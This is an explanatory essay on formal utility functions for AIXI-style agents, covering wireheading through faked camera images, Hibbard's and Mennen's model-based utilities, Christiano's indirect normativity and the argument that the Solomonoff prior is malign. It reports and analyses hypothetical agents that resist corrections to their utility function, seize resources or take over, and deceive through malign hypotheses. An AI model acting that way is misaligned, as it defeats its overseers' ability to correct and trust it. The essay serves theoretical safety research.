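The greenhouse agent gains nothing by threatening Bob, since its utility function doesn't mention him or his button. No one can give it a new goal through its inputs either. A thief who took over the trainer's keyboard could choose what AIXI works for, but could only give Heinisch's agent more percepts, which the same utility function would evaluate.

This holds as long as nobody can rewrite the function. Heinisch also considered an agent that reads its current utility function off a screen. Suppose the agent can switch the display to a function that gives every history the highest score, but doing so would turn it into Ring and Orseau's simpleton. An agent that judges its whole life by the function displayed at the end will make the switch. An agent that adds up the utility shown at each step will switch if the later gain outweighs what it gives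 up now. A third agent judges the future by its current function and has no such reason to switch, but in Heinisch's version it also plans as if that function would guide its later choices.

A commenter on the post illustrated that last problem with a game in which the agent outputs A or B twice. Its utility function assigns 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. Between the two moves, someone swaps the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the coming swap starts with A, hoping for 10. It then picks B under the new function, which leaves it with AB, worth −1 under the original function. An agent that foresees the swap starts with B and gets 1. It would also give up to 9 units of utility to prevent the swap, even if a programmer were making it to correct a mistake.

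The greenhouse agent can succeed more easily by hanging a photograph of ripe tomatoes in front of its camera than by growing tomatoes, because its utility function scores images. The goal-seeking agent that used the delusion box in 2011 already had a utility function of this kind. Alex Mennen's *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) raised this objection to Heinisch's design. Mennen granted that the design is a little better than using rewards, since u also depends on the agent's actions and can penalise those that look like wireheading. But the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties, so they would have to be perfect. A designer who forbids the photograph also has to think of plastic tomatoes and of visitors who might hang the photograph for the agent.

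The function u also receives the agent's commands but not their effects. The same arm movement might water a plant in one possible world and put up a picture in another. If the camera returns the same images in both, the two histories are identical, so every history-based utility function gives them the same score. Mennen proposed applying the utility function to the program that runs the world instead.

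### Comparison with sums of rewards

Scoring whole histories seems to allow many more goals than adding up rewards. But in 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), suggested that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. This is his reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which it is true.

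They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries, where each lottery is a probability distribution over finite histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
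3. Independence: if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference meets these conditions exactly when some utility function u ranks the lotteries by expected utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that this u can then be turned into rewards straight away. The reward for a new step t after history h is the change in utility that it brings:

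r(t; h) = u(ht) − u(h).

If the greenhouse agent's utility starts at 0 and is 2, 5 and 4 after three successive days, the rewards are the daily changes 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 4. Every utility function on finite histories can therefore be written as a sum of rewards, provided that each reward may depend on the entire history. Hutter's model allows this because the environment program has access to the entire history. Apart from limits on the size of a reward, a suitable reward source could give AIXI any goal that Heinisch's agent can have. The two designs differ in where the calculation happens, which determines who can interfere with it.

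It also determines what information the calculation can use. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who sees more than the agent and supplies rewards based on those observations. A gardener who visits the greenhouse can notice the photograph and withhold the reward, but a function built into the agent can use only the camera images and the agent's own actions.

Most practical learning methods use Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. These require a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone. All five conditions hold exactly when

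u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

with the utility of the empty history set to 0. Suppose the goal is to press two different buttons, X and Y, in either order. After X the better continuation is Y, and after Y it is X. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference, so no reward that depends only on the latest press will express this goal. A history-based utility function expresses it easily, with 1 for XY and YX and 0 for XX and YY. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, and had given efficient algorithms for telling which ones they can.

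Some goals cannot be expressed as utility functions either. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi should make as many trips as possible while keeping its risk of an accident at or below 10%. A careful plan makes 5 trips with no risk, and a fast plan makes 10 trips with a risk of 20%. The careful plan is better, because the fast one exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss determines whether the taxi goes out at all, the careful plan averages 2.5 trips and the fast plan averages 5 trips with a risk of exactly 10%, so the fast plan is now better. No function u(h), and so no sum of rewards, ranks the plans this way. Such goals refute Sutton's hypothesis only if they count as rational, and under the four conditions they do not.

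In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, David Abel and Mark Ho (2026) compare rewards to words, with rewards getting their meaning from the preferences they express. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the preference. They see Bowling and colleagues' way of connecting rewards with preferences as one choice among many that researchers have yet to explore. For AIXI, however, adding a constant can change the preference, because some of its hypotheses stop making predictions.

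### Missing probability as death

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) aims to define AIXI for as wide a class of utility functions as possible. The paper does not offer a safe and useful function, and in a post about the work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth does not expect one to be easy to write down. The paper addresses the more basic problem that AIXI's mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so after some histories the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. This is easy to overlook with rewards, because their sum stops growing when the percepts stop. But a general utility function might depend on whether the tomatoes were ripe at the end of the summer, so a history that ends in June has no obvious value.

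An earlier answer came from Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They interpret the missing probability,

L(ha) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | ha),

as the chance, according to hypothesis ν, that the agent dies after taking action a. An agent that receives no further percept can take no further action, since its policy needs a percept to respond to. They proved that AIXI's usual value treats this exactly like entering a state in which every later reward is 0.

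The position of zero on the reward scale therefore affects behaviour. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can, because 0 is then the best total available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change this agent's choices, unlike an ordinary agent's, because the value of death stays at 0 while the values of other actions change.

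They suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself into a threat. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself is also dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to do so is a hard design problem.

AIXI has to learn its environment, and this can lead it to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 10% at each step, and AIXI also considers an otherwise identical environment that never does. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9, so after 22 steps the ratio is less than a tenth of its starting value. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues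 proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the history it lives through, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In the same post, Wyeth argues that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading. A program that stops printing may just be a poor predictor with nothing more to contribute. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance of what comes next, and ξ describes a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability ξ gives it.

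The three-program predictor from the discussion of semimeasures gave probability 0.8 to a 0, 0.1 to a 1 and 0.1 to no bit. If the 0.1 for no bit is interpreted as ignorance about which bit comes next, the probability of a 0 could be anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. If a 0 is worth 1 unit of utility and a 1 is worth 5, the expected utility depends on how that 0.1 is interpreted.

| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Calculation | Expected utility |
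|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.8 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 | 1.3 |
| Worst case | 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 | 1.4 |
| Rescaling to add up to 1 | 1.3 / 0.9 | 1.44 |
| Best case | 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 | 1.8 |

Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case. They calculate it with the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, which for a utility function that is never negative is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

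The integral adds up, over every level b, the probability that ν guarantees for a utility of at least b. In the example, utility is certain to be at least 1, and the guaranteed probability that it reaches any higher level up to 5 is 0.1, so the integral is 1 + 4 · 0.1 = 1.4, as in the table. An agent that maximises the integral picks the policy with the best worst case over the credal set. Equivalently, the agent gives any history that breaks off the utility of its worst possible continuation.

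If the possible rewards are finite in number, never negative and include 0, this pessimistic value equals AIXI's usual one. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, the same rewards as under the death reading. The death reading is more flexible in general, since a designer could give a history that ends in June any utility, including one that no worst case would produce. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some principled way of rescaling would be better.

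### The perilous environment

The two readings can lead to opposite actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of ½ that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights sum to 1.

Under the usual value, always choosing action 1 earns ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. With action 2, the reward at step t arrives only if the interaction has survived t risks, which has probability 2^(−t). The total is

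2 · (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the safe policy is better.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy more than 2/3, because the possible rewards here do not include 0, but they do not give the figure. It can be calculated as follows. The interaction ends after exactly n rewards with probability 2^(−(n+1)). By then the agent has collected 2 − 2 · 2^(−n), and the worst continuation pays 1 at every later step, which adds 2^(−n). The value is

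Σ 2^(−(n+1)) · (2 − 2^(−n)) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, with n running from 0 to infinity.

The safe policy is still worth 1, so the ranking reverses. An agent that treats missing probability as ignorance expects at least 1 per step whatever happens, and the risky action can only increase that amount.

| Possible rewards | Usual value: safe, risky | Choquet value: safe, risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2/3 | 1, 4/3 |
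| 0, 1 and 2, with 0 never paid | 1, 2/3 | 1, 2/3 |
| 0 and 1, after subtracting 1 from both | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 |

In the same calculation, subtracting 1 from both rewards reverses the usual ranking, as Martin and colleagues' results would suggest, but doesn't change the Choquet ranking. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if the environment never gives it, reverses the Choquet ranking but doesn't change the usual one. Under either method, a seemingly minor choice about how to specify rewards determines whether the agent takes the risk. If the interaction ends because the machine has been destroyed, the Choquet agent in the first row has made a serious mistake.

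### When a best policy exists

Even with no missing probability, some utility functions leave the agent without a best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that first takes action 1 at step t receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. All other rewards are 0 and there is no discounting. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Mennen had described nearly the same case in 2012 and shown that an agent that always moves towards the highest value still within reach would wait forever. One of Mennen's remedies was for the agent to choose a policy at the start whose value is within a small margin of the limit, and then stick to it. With a margin of 0.01, the agent could commit to acting at step 101.

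The other remedy, which Wyeth and Hutter also adopt, is to require u to be continuous, so that a long enough opening stretch of any history fixes its utility to any desired precision. The waiting example fails this requirement because after a million steps of waiting, the final utility could still be 0 or nearly 1. Discounting restores continuity by making distant steps matter less. If acting at step t gives utility 0.9^t · (1 − 1/t), the best time to act is step 4. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function in their setting. Continuity also bounds utility. Without bounds, the expected utility may not exist, because utilities can grow faster from one hypothesis to the next than the weights 2^(−K(ν)) shrink.

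A computer can approximate ξ from below by running more programs for longer, so its estimate of each probability never falls. In their last result, Wyeth and Hutter proved that the Choquet value can also be approximated from below if u is continuous, never negative and itself approximable from below. The Choquet value counts probability that the computer has not yet found as leading to the worst continuation, so finding it cannot lower the estimate. Under the death reading with negative rewards, newly found probability may lower the estimate, so approximation from below is not always possible.

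The practical gain is small, because known methods for approximating AIXI's choices already work with a weaker property, in which the estimates may move up and down before they settle. The stronger property can help prove that AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, approaches AIXI as its limits on program length and running time grow, because AIXItl relies on programs that provably never overestimate their value. Whether the proof works depends on the strength of the logical system AIXItl uses to check those programs.

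## Utility functions over the hidden state of the world (from 2012)

A history-based utility function cannot distinguish ripe tomatoes from a photograph of them, because its only inputs are images and commands. In 2012 Alex Mennen and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, each proposed a utility function that scores the actual tomatoes. The agent still observes the greenhouse only through its camera, so the utility function has to apply to the greenhouse as the agent's model represents it.

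### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard set out the idea in *Model-based Utility Functions* and developed it further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He arrived at it by considering his own motives. When his dogs are out of sight and silent, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfies him. A film on television changes his idea of a story but not of the real world.

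The agent works in four steps:

1. It explores for M steps and then picks the program q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−ℓ(q)), which balances fit against length. AIXI would keep every program that fits, but this agent keeps only the best one.
2. It infers what happened out of sight. Running q produces a sequence z of internal states as well as percepts. Since q is partly random, several such sequences may fit the same history, and Bayes' theorem gives each a probability P(z | h, q).
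3. It applies the utility function to those states and averages: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over every z that fits h.
4. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted sum of u.

Suppose the greenhouse agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the tomatoes are ripe. Harvesting ripe tomatoes is worth 1, watering unripe ones is worth 0.5, and the wrong choice is worth 0. If the agent hangs up the photograph, the camera will show ripe tomatoes whether or not the real ones are ripe. The agent's model accounts for its actions, so the image leaves the estimate at 30%. The best choice is to water, which is worth 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35 on average. If the agent looks at the plants instead, it can harvest when they are ripe and water when they are not, which is worth 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Faking the image can't raise the agent's expected utility, because the agent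 uses the same model to predict the fake and to interpret it.

### Why the agent keeps observing

Hibbard's example is a world with three hidden switches, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. Switch s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, and off otherwise, except that with probability 1% it does the opposite. The agent has two sensors, which show s and v. It can override both sensors with values of its choice, and this ability is a simple delusion box. At each step the agent guesses on or off, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

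During training, the sensors usually run through a cycle of seven pairs of readings. Each pair has only four possible values, so the readings alone cannot track the position in the cycle. If the agent overrides the sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the override, so something other than the sensors must store the position. Hibbard used a short computer program to check that no other equally short set of rules produces the cycle, and he argues that with enough training the agent will almost certainly learn the correct model. In that model, only r fits the description "not observed".

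The agent's utility at each step is now the probability that its guess about r is right. Overriding the sensors does not affect r, but it hides the evidence about r. Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 99% with working sensors and 50% without them. His rules allow perfect accuracy with working sensors, because r copies the value of s that the agent saw one step earlier. Overriding the sensors for a single step does little harm, but each such step carries a 1% chance of missing an irregularity in s. After 69 of them, the agent has more likely than not missed at least one. It therefore does not override its sensors.

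In a second example, the agent has to predict the value of a switch that its sensor does show. The switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, so the agent can be right 87.5% of the time if it watches the switch and 50% of the time if it overrides the sensor.

Both examples reward correct guesses, so the agent has an obvious reason to observe. Its actions also don't affect the switches. The greenhouse calculation extends the reasoning to agents that change the world, but only while observing can still improve their choices. Hibbard accepts that an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world would no longer need to observe it. Such an agent would gain nothing from faking its observations, but it would also have no reason to protect its camera. He replies that the real universe is random, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

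### What the designer has to know in advance

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) reduces the result to three conditions: the agent has some foreknowledge of a stochastic environment, it has a utility function instead of a reward, and that function refers to its internal model of the environment.

The hard part is knowing in advance what the learned model will contain. The phrase "the variable that is not observed" works only if the model contains exactly one unobserved variable. With a fourth switch, also hidden, the phrase would fit two variables, and with a third sensor it would fit none. Hibbard calls the phrase a prior assumption about the environment, and expects designers of advanced agents to find descriptions flexible enough to match whatever the agent learns. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent would have to find John Smith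 and his health in a model that no human designed, and Hibbard says a real agent would need a more detailed description.

Errors in the model also become errors in the utility function. Hibbard points out that errors in the model would be dangerous anyway, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. To reduce such errors, he wants the agent to relearn its model and recompute its utility function as it gains experience. But an agent that maximises its current utility function may try to prevent the next update, much as the agent in the game with A and B would pay to stop the swap.

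### Mennen's utility over programs

Mennen kept AIXI's full mixture of programs and changed one part of the equation. In Heinisch's design, the quantity that the agent maximises and sums ends with

u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

In Mennen's, it ends with

Σ{q} U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Both sums are over the programs q that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ. Heinisch's function gives all these programs the same score because it scores only the history, whereas Mennen's U scores each program separately. A program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in the world, so U can be calculated by running the program and scoring how desirable the result is. U can therefore give a low score to a program in which the camera points at a photograph. Mennen concluded that this agent would be in no danger of wireheading. U also has to be bounded so that its expected value exists,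 as *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) had shown.

Heinisch replied in a second post, *Save the Princess: A Tale of AIXI and Utility*, and proved that the two designs can express the same preferences. For any U, let u(h) be the average of U over the programs q that fit h, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)). An agent with this u makes the same choices as Mennen's. Suppose a program with real tomatoes has three quarters of the weight and a score of 1, and a program with a photograph has the rest and a score of 0. The history then gets a score of 0.75. An agent with a history-based function can thus resist the photograph, but only if someone has already worked into the function what probably lies behind every possible series of images, a calculation that the agent does itself in Mennen's version.

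The two versions also differ in computability. Even if a computer can approximate U from below with estimates that never decrease, averaging requires dividing by the incomputable ξ, and the resulting estimates may both rise and fall. Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's version for this reason.

Heinisch still doubted that this approach solved wireheading, because the designers must specify which combinations of programs and actions contain a delusion box. Mennen answered that AIXI already considers both a program and its imitations, which send the agent the same percepts while doing something else in the background. This is true, but U still has to distinguish them. Heinisch's post also proves that an agent with a well-specified utility function will not build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every program in which a box is possible and assigned a score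 of 0 to using the box. The post's title refers to designers who fail at this and want an agent to rescue a princess, but get one that rescues a princess in Super Mario.

### Programs without labels

To write down U, a designer needs a rule for finding tomatoes in any program that might predict the camera images. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* calls this difficulty "unknown representation". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme that starts from AIXI, still listed "value ontology" among its subproblems in 2023.

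Yudkowsky argues that only a program's output has an agreed meaning, because it has to match the webcam's signal. The program may contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but the designer doesn't know its format or where to look in it. Two small programs illustrate the problem. Their camera sends a 1 when a ripe tomato is in view and a 0 otherwise.

| | Program R: a room | Program T: a recording |
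|---|---|---|
| Memory | The age of a tomato, starting at 0 | A film with the frames 1, 1, 0 |
| At each step | Add 1 to the age; at age 3, pick the tomato and return to 0 | Show the next frame; after the last, rewind |
| Output | 1 if the age is above 0, otherwise 0 | The frame on show |

Both programs print 110110110… forever. A person reading the table would find a tomato in R and none in T. But the universal machine receives only strings of bits, without the words "tomato" and "film". Each program's memory cycles through three states, so only the labels distinguish the plant from the recording. A detailed simulation of a greenhouse would have far more structure, and a clever reader might recognise it. U would then have to include a general method for recognising tomatoes in every format a program could use.

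*Ontology identification* also describes an extreme case, a program that simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and predicts the webcam's next bits. To extract any information about the outside world, U would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilisation, and decode its thoughts.

Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, seems to rule out a general method. It concerns the function that a program computes, meaning the output the program gives for each input. No procedure can decide for every program whether this function has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print a 1.

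However, R and T compute the same function, so the theorem does not cover properties like the presence of a tomato. Fox (2024) gives a broader warning of this sort in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Other researchers had argued in 2021 that nobody can decide in general whether an intelligent machine is contained. Fox finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait, so deciding this may be possible.

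A direct argument proves that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever simulate a hidden tomato. Given any program p, we can write another that prints the camera feed while running p in the background, and starts to simulate a tomato if p ever halts. A procedure that could tell whether this second program will ever simulate a tomato could also tell whether p halts, which no procedure can do for every p. But the argument holds only if running time is unlimited. If the agent's life ends at step m, a computer can run each fitting program until it has printed m percepts and record every state along the way. The designer would then have a complete record of what happened inside each program, but would still need a definition of a tomato to apply to it.

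### What evidence cannot settle

Even if a designer could label every program correctly, the agent might never find out which one is true. Suppose R is 12 bits long and T is 10, so T has four times the weight of R. Since both predict every image equally well, R keeps 1/5 of their combined weight and T keeps 4/5, however long the agent watches.

This matters when the best action differs between the two programs. Suppose the agent must decide after the last image whether to turn on a sprinkler. In R, the plant needs water, so turning the sprinkler on is worth 1 and leaving it off is worth 0. Suppose T also specifies that the film plays on a screen in front of the camera and that the real plants behind the screen would rot with more water, so turning the sprinkler on is worth 0 and leaving it off is worth 1. Turning it on then has an expected utility of 0.2 and leaving it off has 0.8, so the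 agent leaves it off. On a universal machine where the two programs' lengths are swapped, the agent would turn it on, and a million more days of images would not change either decision.

An agent that can move its camera will rule out many such recordings. But for any program with real tomatoes, there is another that gives the same percepts for every possible action and differs only out of view. The prior may favour the straightforward program, since simple laws that apply everywhere can take fewer bits than laws with an exception for places nobody sees. Whether it does depends on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the error bound, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, found that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

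A commenter on Heinisch's second post raised a different problem for agents in a world at least as complex as they are. None of the agent's hypotheses then contains the true state of the world, so the agent can only apply U to approximations. It selects these for how well they predict its sensor readings, and they need not preserve what U is supposed to measure. For example, a model that tracks the colour of the tomatoes may predict the camera images almost perfectly but omit whether the tomatoes are edible. The commenter saw no reason to expect a model that predicts the sensors well to be accurate about what U measures, unless the designer makes a further assumption about U.

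One possible remedy is to consider only hypotheses that a designer can read. The agent in Hibbard's example chooses between dynamic Bayesian networks, which are lists of variables with rules for how each depends on the others and on the previous step. Unlike an arbitrary program, such a network gives a definite meaning to "the variable that is not observed" and to the cause of a camera image. *Ontology identification* suggests these networks as one example of a more readable class, and notes that they can represent any computer with bounded memory. That generality limits the remedy, because the best network for the real world might simulate some other program, which in turn simulates the world. The network's variables would then be the memory cells of a simulated computer, and the designer would again have to find the tomatoes in an unlabelled program.

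## Defining a goal by predicting a person's considered judgement (from 2012)

A designer who scores programs has to recognise a tomato in unlabelled memory and decide beforehand what matters besides tomatoes. In April 2012 the computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested leaving both tasks to a person who exists only in the goal's definition. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) builds this definition from the universal prior, which AIXI uses only for prediction. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a procedure that works out what is valuable, instead of specifying the values themselves.

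### From a recording to a utility

The definition has four steps:

1. Researchers record a large amount of data about one person's brain, such as scans from many hours of reading, listening and answering questions.
2. The universal prior picks out a program H that reproduces the recording. Given what the person saw and heard, H outputs what the brain did. It can also respond to inputs that the person never received.
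3. The definition connects H to T, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and speed. The modelled person can run programs on T, read the results and think for as long as they like.
4. When the person has finished, they enter a number. This number is the utility U, which the agent tries to make as high as possible.

Although the person enters only a single number, the agent can influence it. The person can use T to simulate whole universes, including one that contains the agent, and can base the number on what the agent does there. If the greenhouse agent hangs up its photograph, the person can look behind it, find the empty beds and enter 0.1 instead of 0.9. The way the person scores the agent's conduct thus serves as the agent's utility function.

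U is the result of a mathematical calculation, so nothing the agent does can physically change it. The agent has to reason that its simulated copy will choose as it does. Participants in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion of the essay, assumed that the agent would use updateless decision theory. Unlike AIXI, an agent using this theory takes account of every place where its decision procedure appears.

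The formula contains only the recording, a universal machine and the rules for T. It doesn't list values, because the person works those out. It also doesn't refer to the agent's world model, so the agent can describe the world in any ontology. If a general method for finding tomatoes in unlabelled programs is needed, the modelled person can spend a thousand years looking for one. U depends on the conclusions the person would reach after long thought, so the proposal differs from inferring a utility function from someone's choices or imitating their behaviour.

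Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an agent pursues it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Whether the recording identifies the person

Many programs reproduce any given recording. Suppose one of them is an accurate model of the person's brain, and another runs the same model but reverses every answer once the recording ends. If the second program needs 30 extra bits to specify the switch, the universal prior gives it about a billionth of the first one's weight, so arbitrary faults of this kind have little effect on the predictions.

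It's less clear what happens with programs simpler than the accurate model. Such a program might predict how the person talks in a laboratory but not how they would reason through an unfamiliar moral problem. More data would rule out some of these programs, but the recording covers ordinary human life, while the deliberation might last for centuries in a setting that no human has experienced. The definition depends on the simplest explanation of the recording also being correct about that setting.

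### Whether the deliberation stays sane

One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box for life to decide whether Brad should be cured of cancer. The prisoner might become mentally ill or answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. Its members could be copies of the person, or other people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

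Another participant thought this far too hard for one person, who would have to organise a productive society and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Total control over one's surroundings also brings temptations, and the person might put off the task forever. Christiano conceded that values could change in other ways. Someone who finds an infinitely fast computer on their desk will realise that they are hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If they turn out to be selfish, they might direct the agent to serve the modelled people at the expense of living people.

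Christiano's replies make a good outcome plausible but don't establish it. The deliberation's output is a prediction of human values rather than what we mean by them, since we can already describe ways in which the deliberation could go wrong. Nobody could inspect the society that produces that output.

### Whether an agent could reason about U

No agent could calculate U. Christiano pointed out that people can't calculate it either, yet they can tell that torturing humans would probably lower it. An agent as clever as a person should be able to draw the same conclusion.

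A participant in the discussion replied by proposing to replace the recording in the formula with its cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can recover the original in practice, and to add an instruction to search all possible recordings for the one that matches. The value of U stays the same, and we still know that torture would probably lower it, because we know whose brain the researchers scanned. An agent that has only the formula and can't break the code can't reach this conclusion. So our confidence about U comes partly from knowing how the formula was made.

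Christiano answered that the agent could observe how well humans predict one another and borrow their models, or could ask them. The critic doubted that an agent with realistic computing power could build a usable model of a human from the scans, and wondered what it would ask, given that nobody can formalise "torture". Christiano later described this as a basic concern about the 2012 version, since an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract goal. In the meantime it might seize resources, since these would help with almost any value of U it could discover. A more hopeful participant thought that an agent clever enough to see the use of taking over the world would also see that it should do so without destroying anything, but this assumes that the agent would understand U, which was the point in doubt.

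### Malign hypotheses

The universal prior itself may be a more serious problem, because it decides which program serves as H. Christiano argued in 2016, in *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that many of the programs with the most weight might contain intelligent beings who are trying to influence whoever uses the prior. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument with rough estimates. Its premises are as follows:

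1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which reasoners evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. He guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method of reading off bits would take about 16 bytes, and puts the plausible range at 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. Some of these reasoners discover that their physics is simple. They realise that a short program generates their universe, and so that what they do affects the universal prior. Some of them want to use this to gain influence in other universes.
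3. They work out the simplest ways in which a program might read bits from their universe, and take control of those places.
4. They work out which predictions matter. By simulating other civilisations, they find the occasions on which someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, and concentrate on these.
5. They predict accurately until a false prediction would serve their aims.

The fourth premise accounts for much of their advantage. Xu guesses that reasoners could consider only one in a million to one in a billion choices of universal machine, and only one decision in a thousand. They could then give the remaining cases a billion to a trillion times the weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. An honest program has no such list of important cases and has to specify a universe, then identify one particular camera on one planet.

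A malign hypothesis can predict well and then turn malign without extra bits for the switch, because the reasoners inside it decide when to deceive. The program that reverses the person's answers needed 30 bits for an instruction to switch, which made it longer than a program that just predicts well.

Solomonoff's error bound doesn't rule this out. Suppose malign programs together start with 2^100 times the weight of the honest one. The honest program will then outweigh them after at most about 100 errors, one for each factor of 2. But one error could be enough if it persuades somebody to build a machine that the reasoners designed.

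Christiano's own definition of U is an especially tempting target because whoever controls H controls everything the agent does. A malign program could reproduce the brain recording perfectly and then, once connected to T, enter numbers that reflect its inhabitants' values. No later observation would expose the program, because the recording is already complete. Xu considers using the prior to define a utility function for the entire future, and expects the result to represent some simulated universe. If the reasoners bargain with other civilisations, the utility function might include a fraction of human values.

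### Whether the reasoners could find their output

Michael Cohen disputed the third premise in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). In the formal model, a program computes on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can't read. Nothing on the work tapes depends on what the output tape contains, so reasoners who live on the work tapes can't find out which of their actions affect the output.

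Cohen's example is a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible sets of instructions, or about 127 bits, and reasoners who know everything else about their universe can still only guess which set is right. Cohen added that a civilisation would have little reason to make changes to its world that require sacrifices, based on a guess so unlikely to be right. If it believed that its simulation runs only while the predictions are right, most of its members would also oppose a deliberate error.

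Christiano accepted the calculation but rejected the conclusion, because the honest program also needs an output rule. A rule that reads the pixels of a particular camera on Earth requires a lot of extra code. A civilisation could write its message in star-sized clumps of matter or in the highest-energy events in its universe, which a much shorter rule might pick out. It could also use many such channels at once and ignore the rules it could not control. If the probability that it tried were only 1%, the penalty would be 7 bits.

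The table shows how such a comparison might come out. The 127 and 7 bits are the figures above, and the others are invented.

| What has to be specified | Honest program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits | 127 bits |
| That the reasoners make the attempt | 0 | 7 bits |
| Which prediction they target | 0 | 66 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 400 bits |

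Here the malign program has 2^100 times the weight of the honest one. If a program could locate the camera in fewer than 200 bits, the honest program would have more weight. Cohen and Christiano disagree about most of these rows, and nobody knows how to calculate the values for a real camera. Cohen's strongest point is that the reasoners have to do something that looks unreasonable from their position at each stage, and a few bits for each step may add up to more than their advantage. But he has to show that locating a camera takes fewer bits, and the argument about output tapes doesn't show that.

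### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

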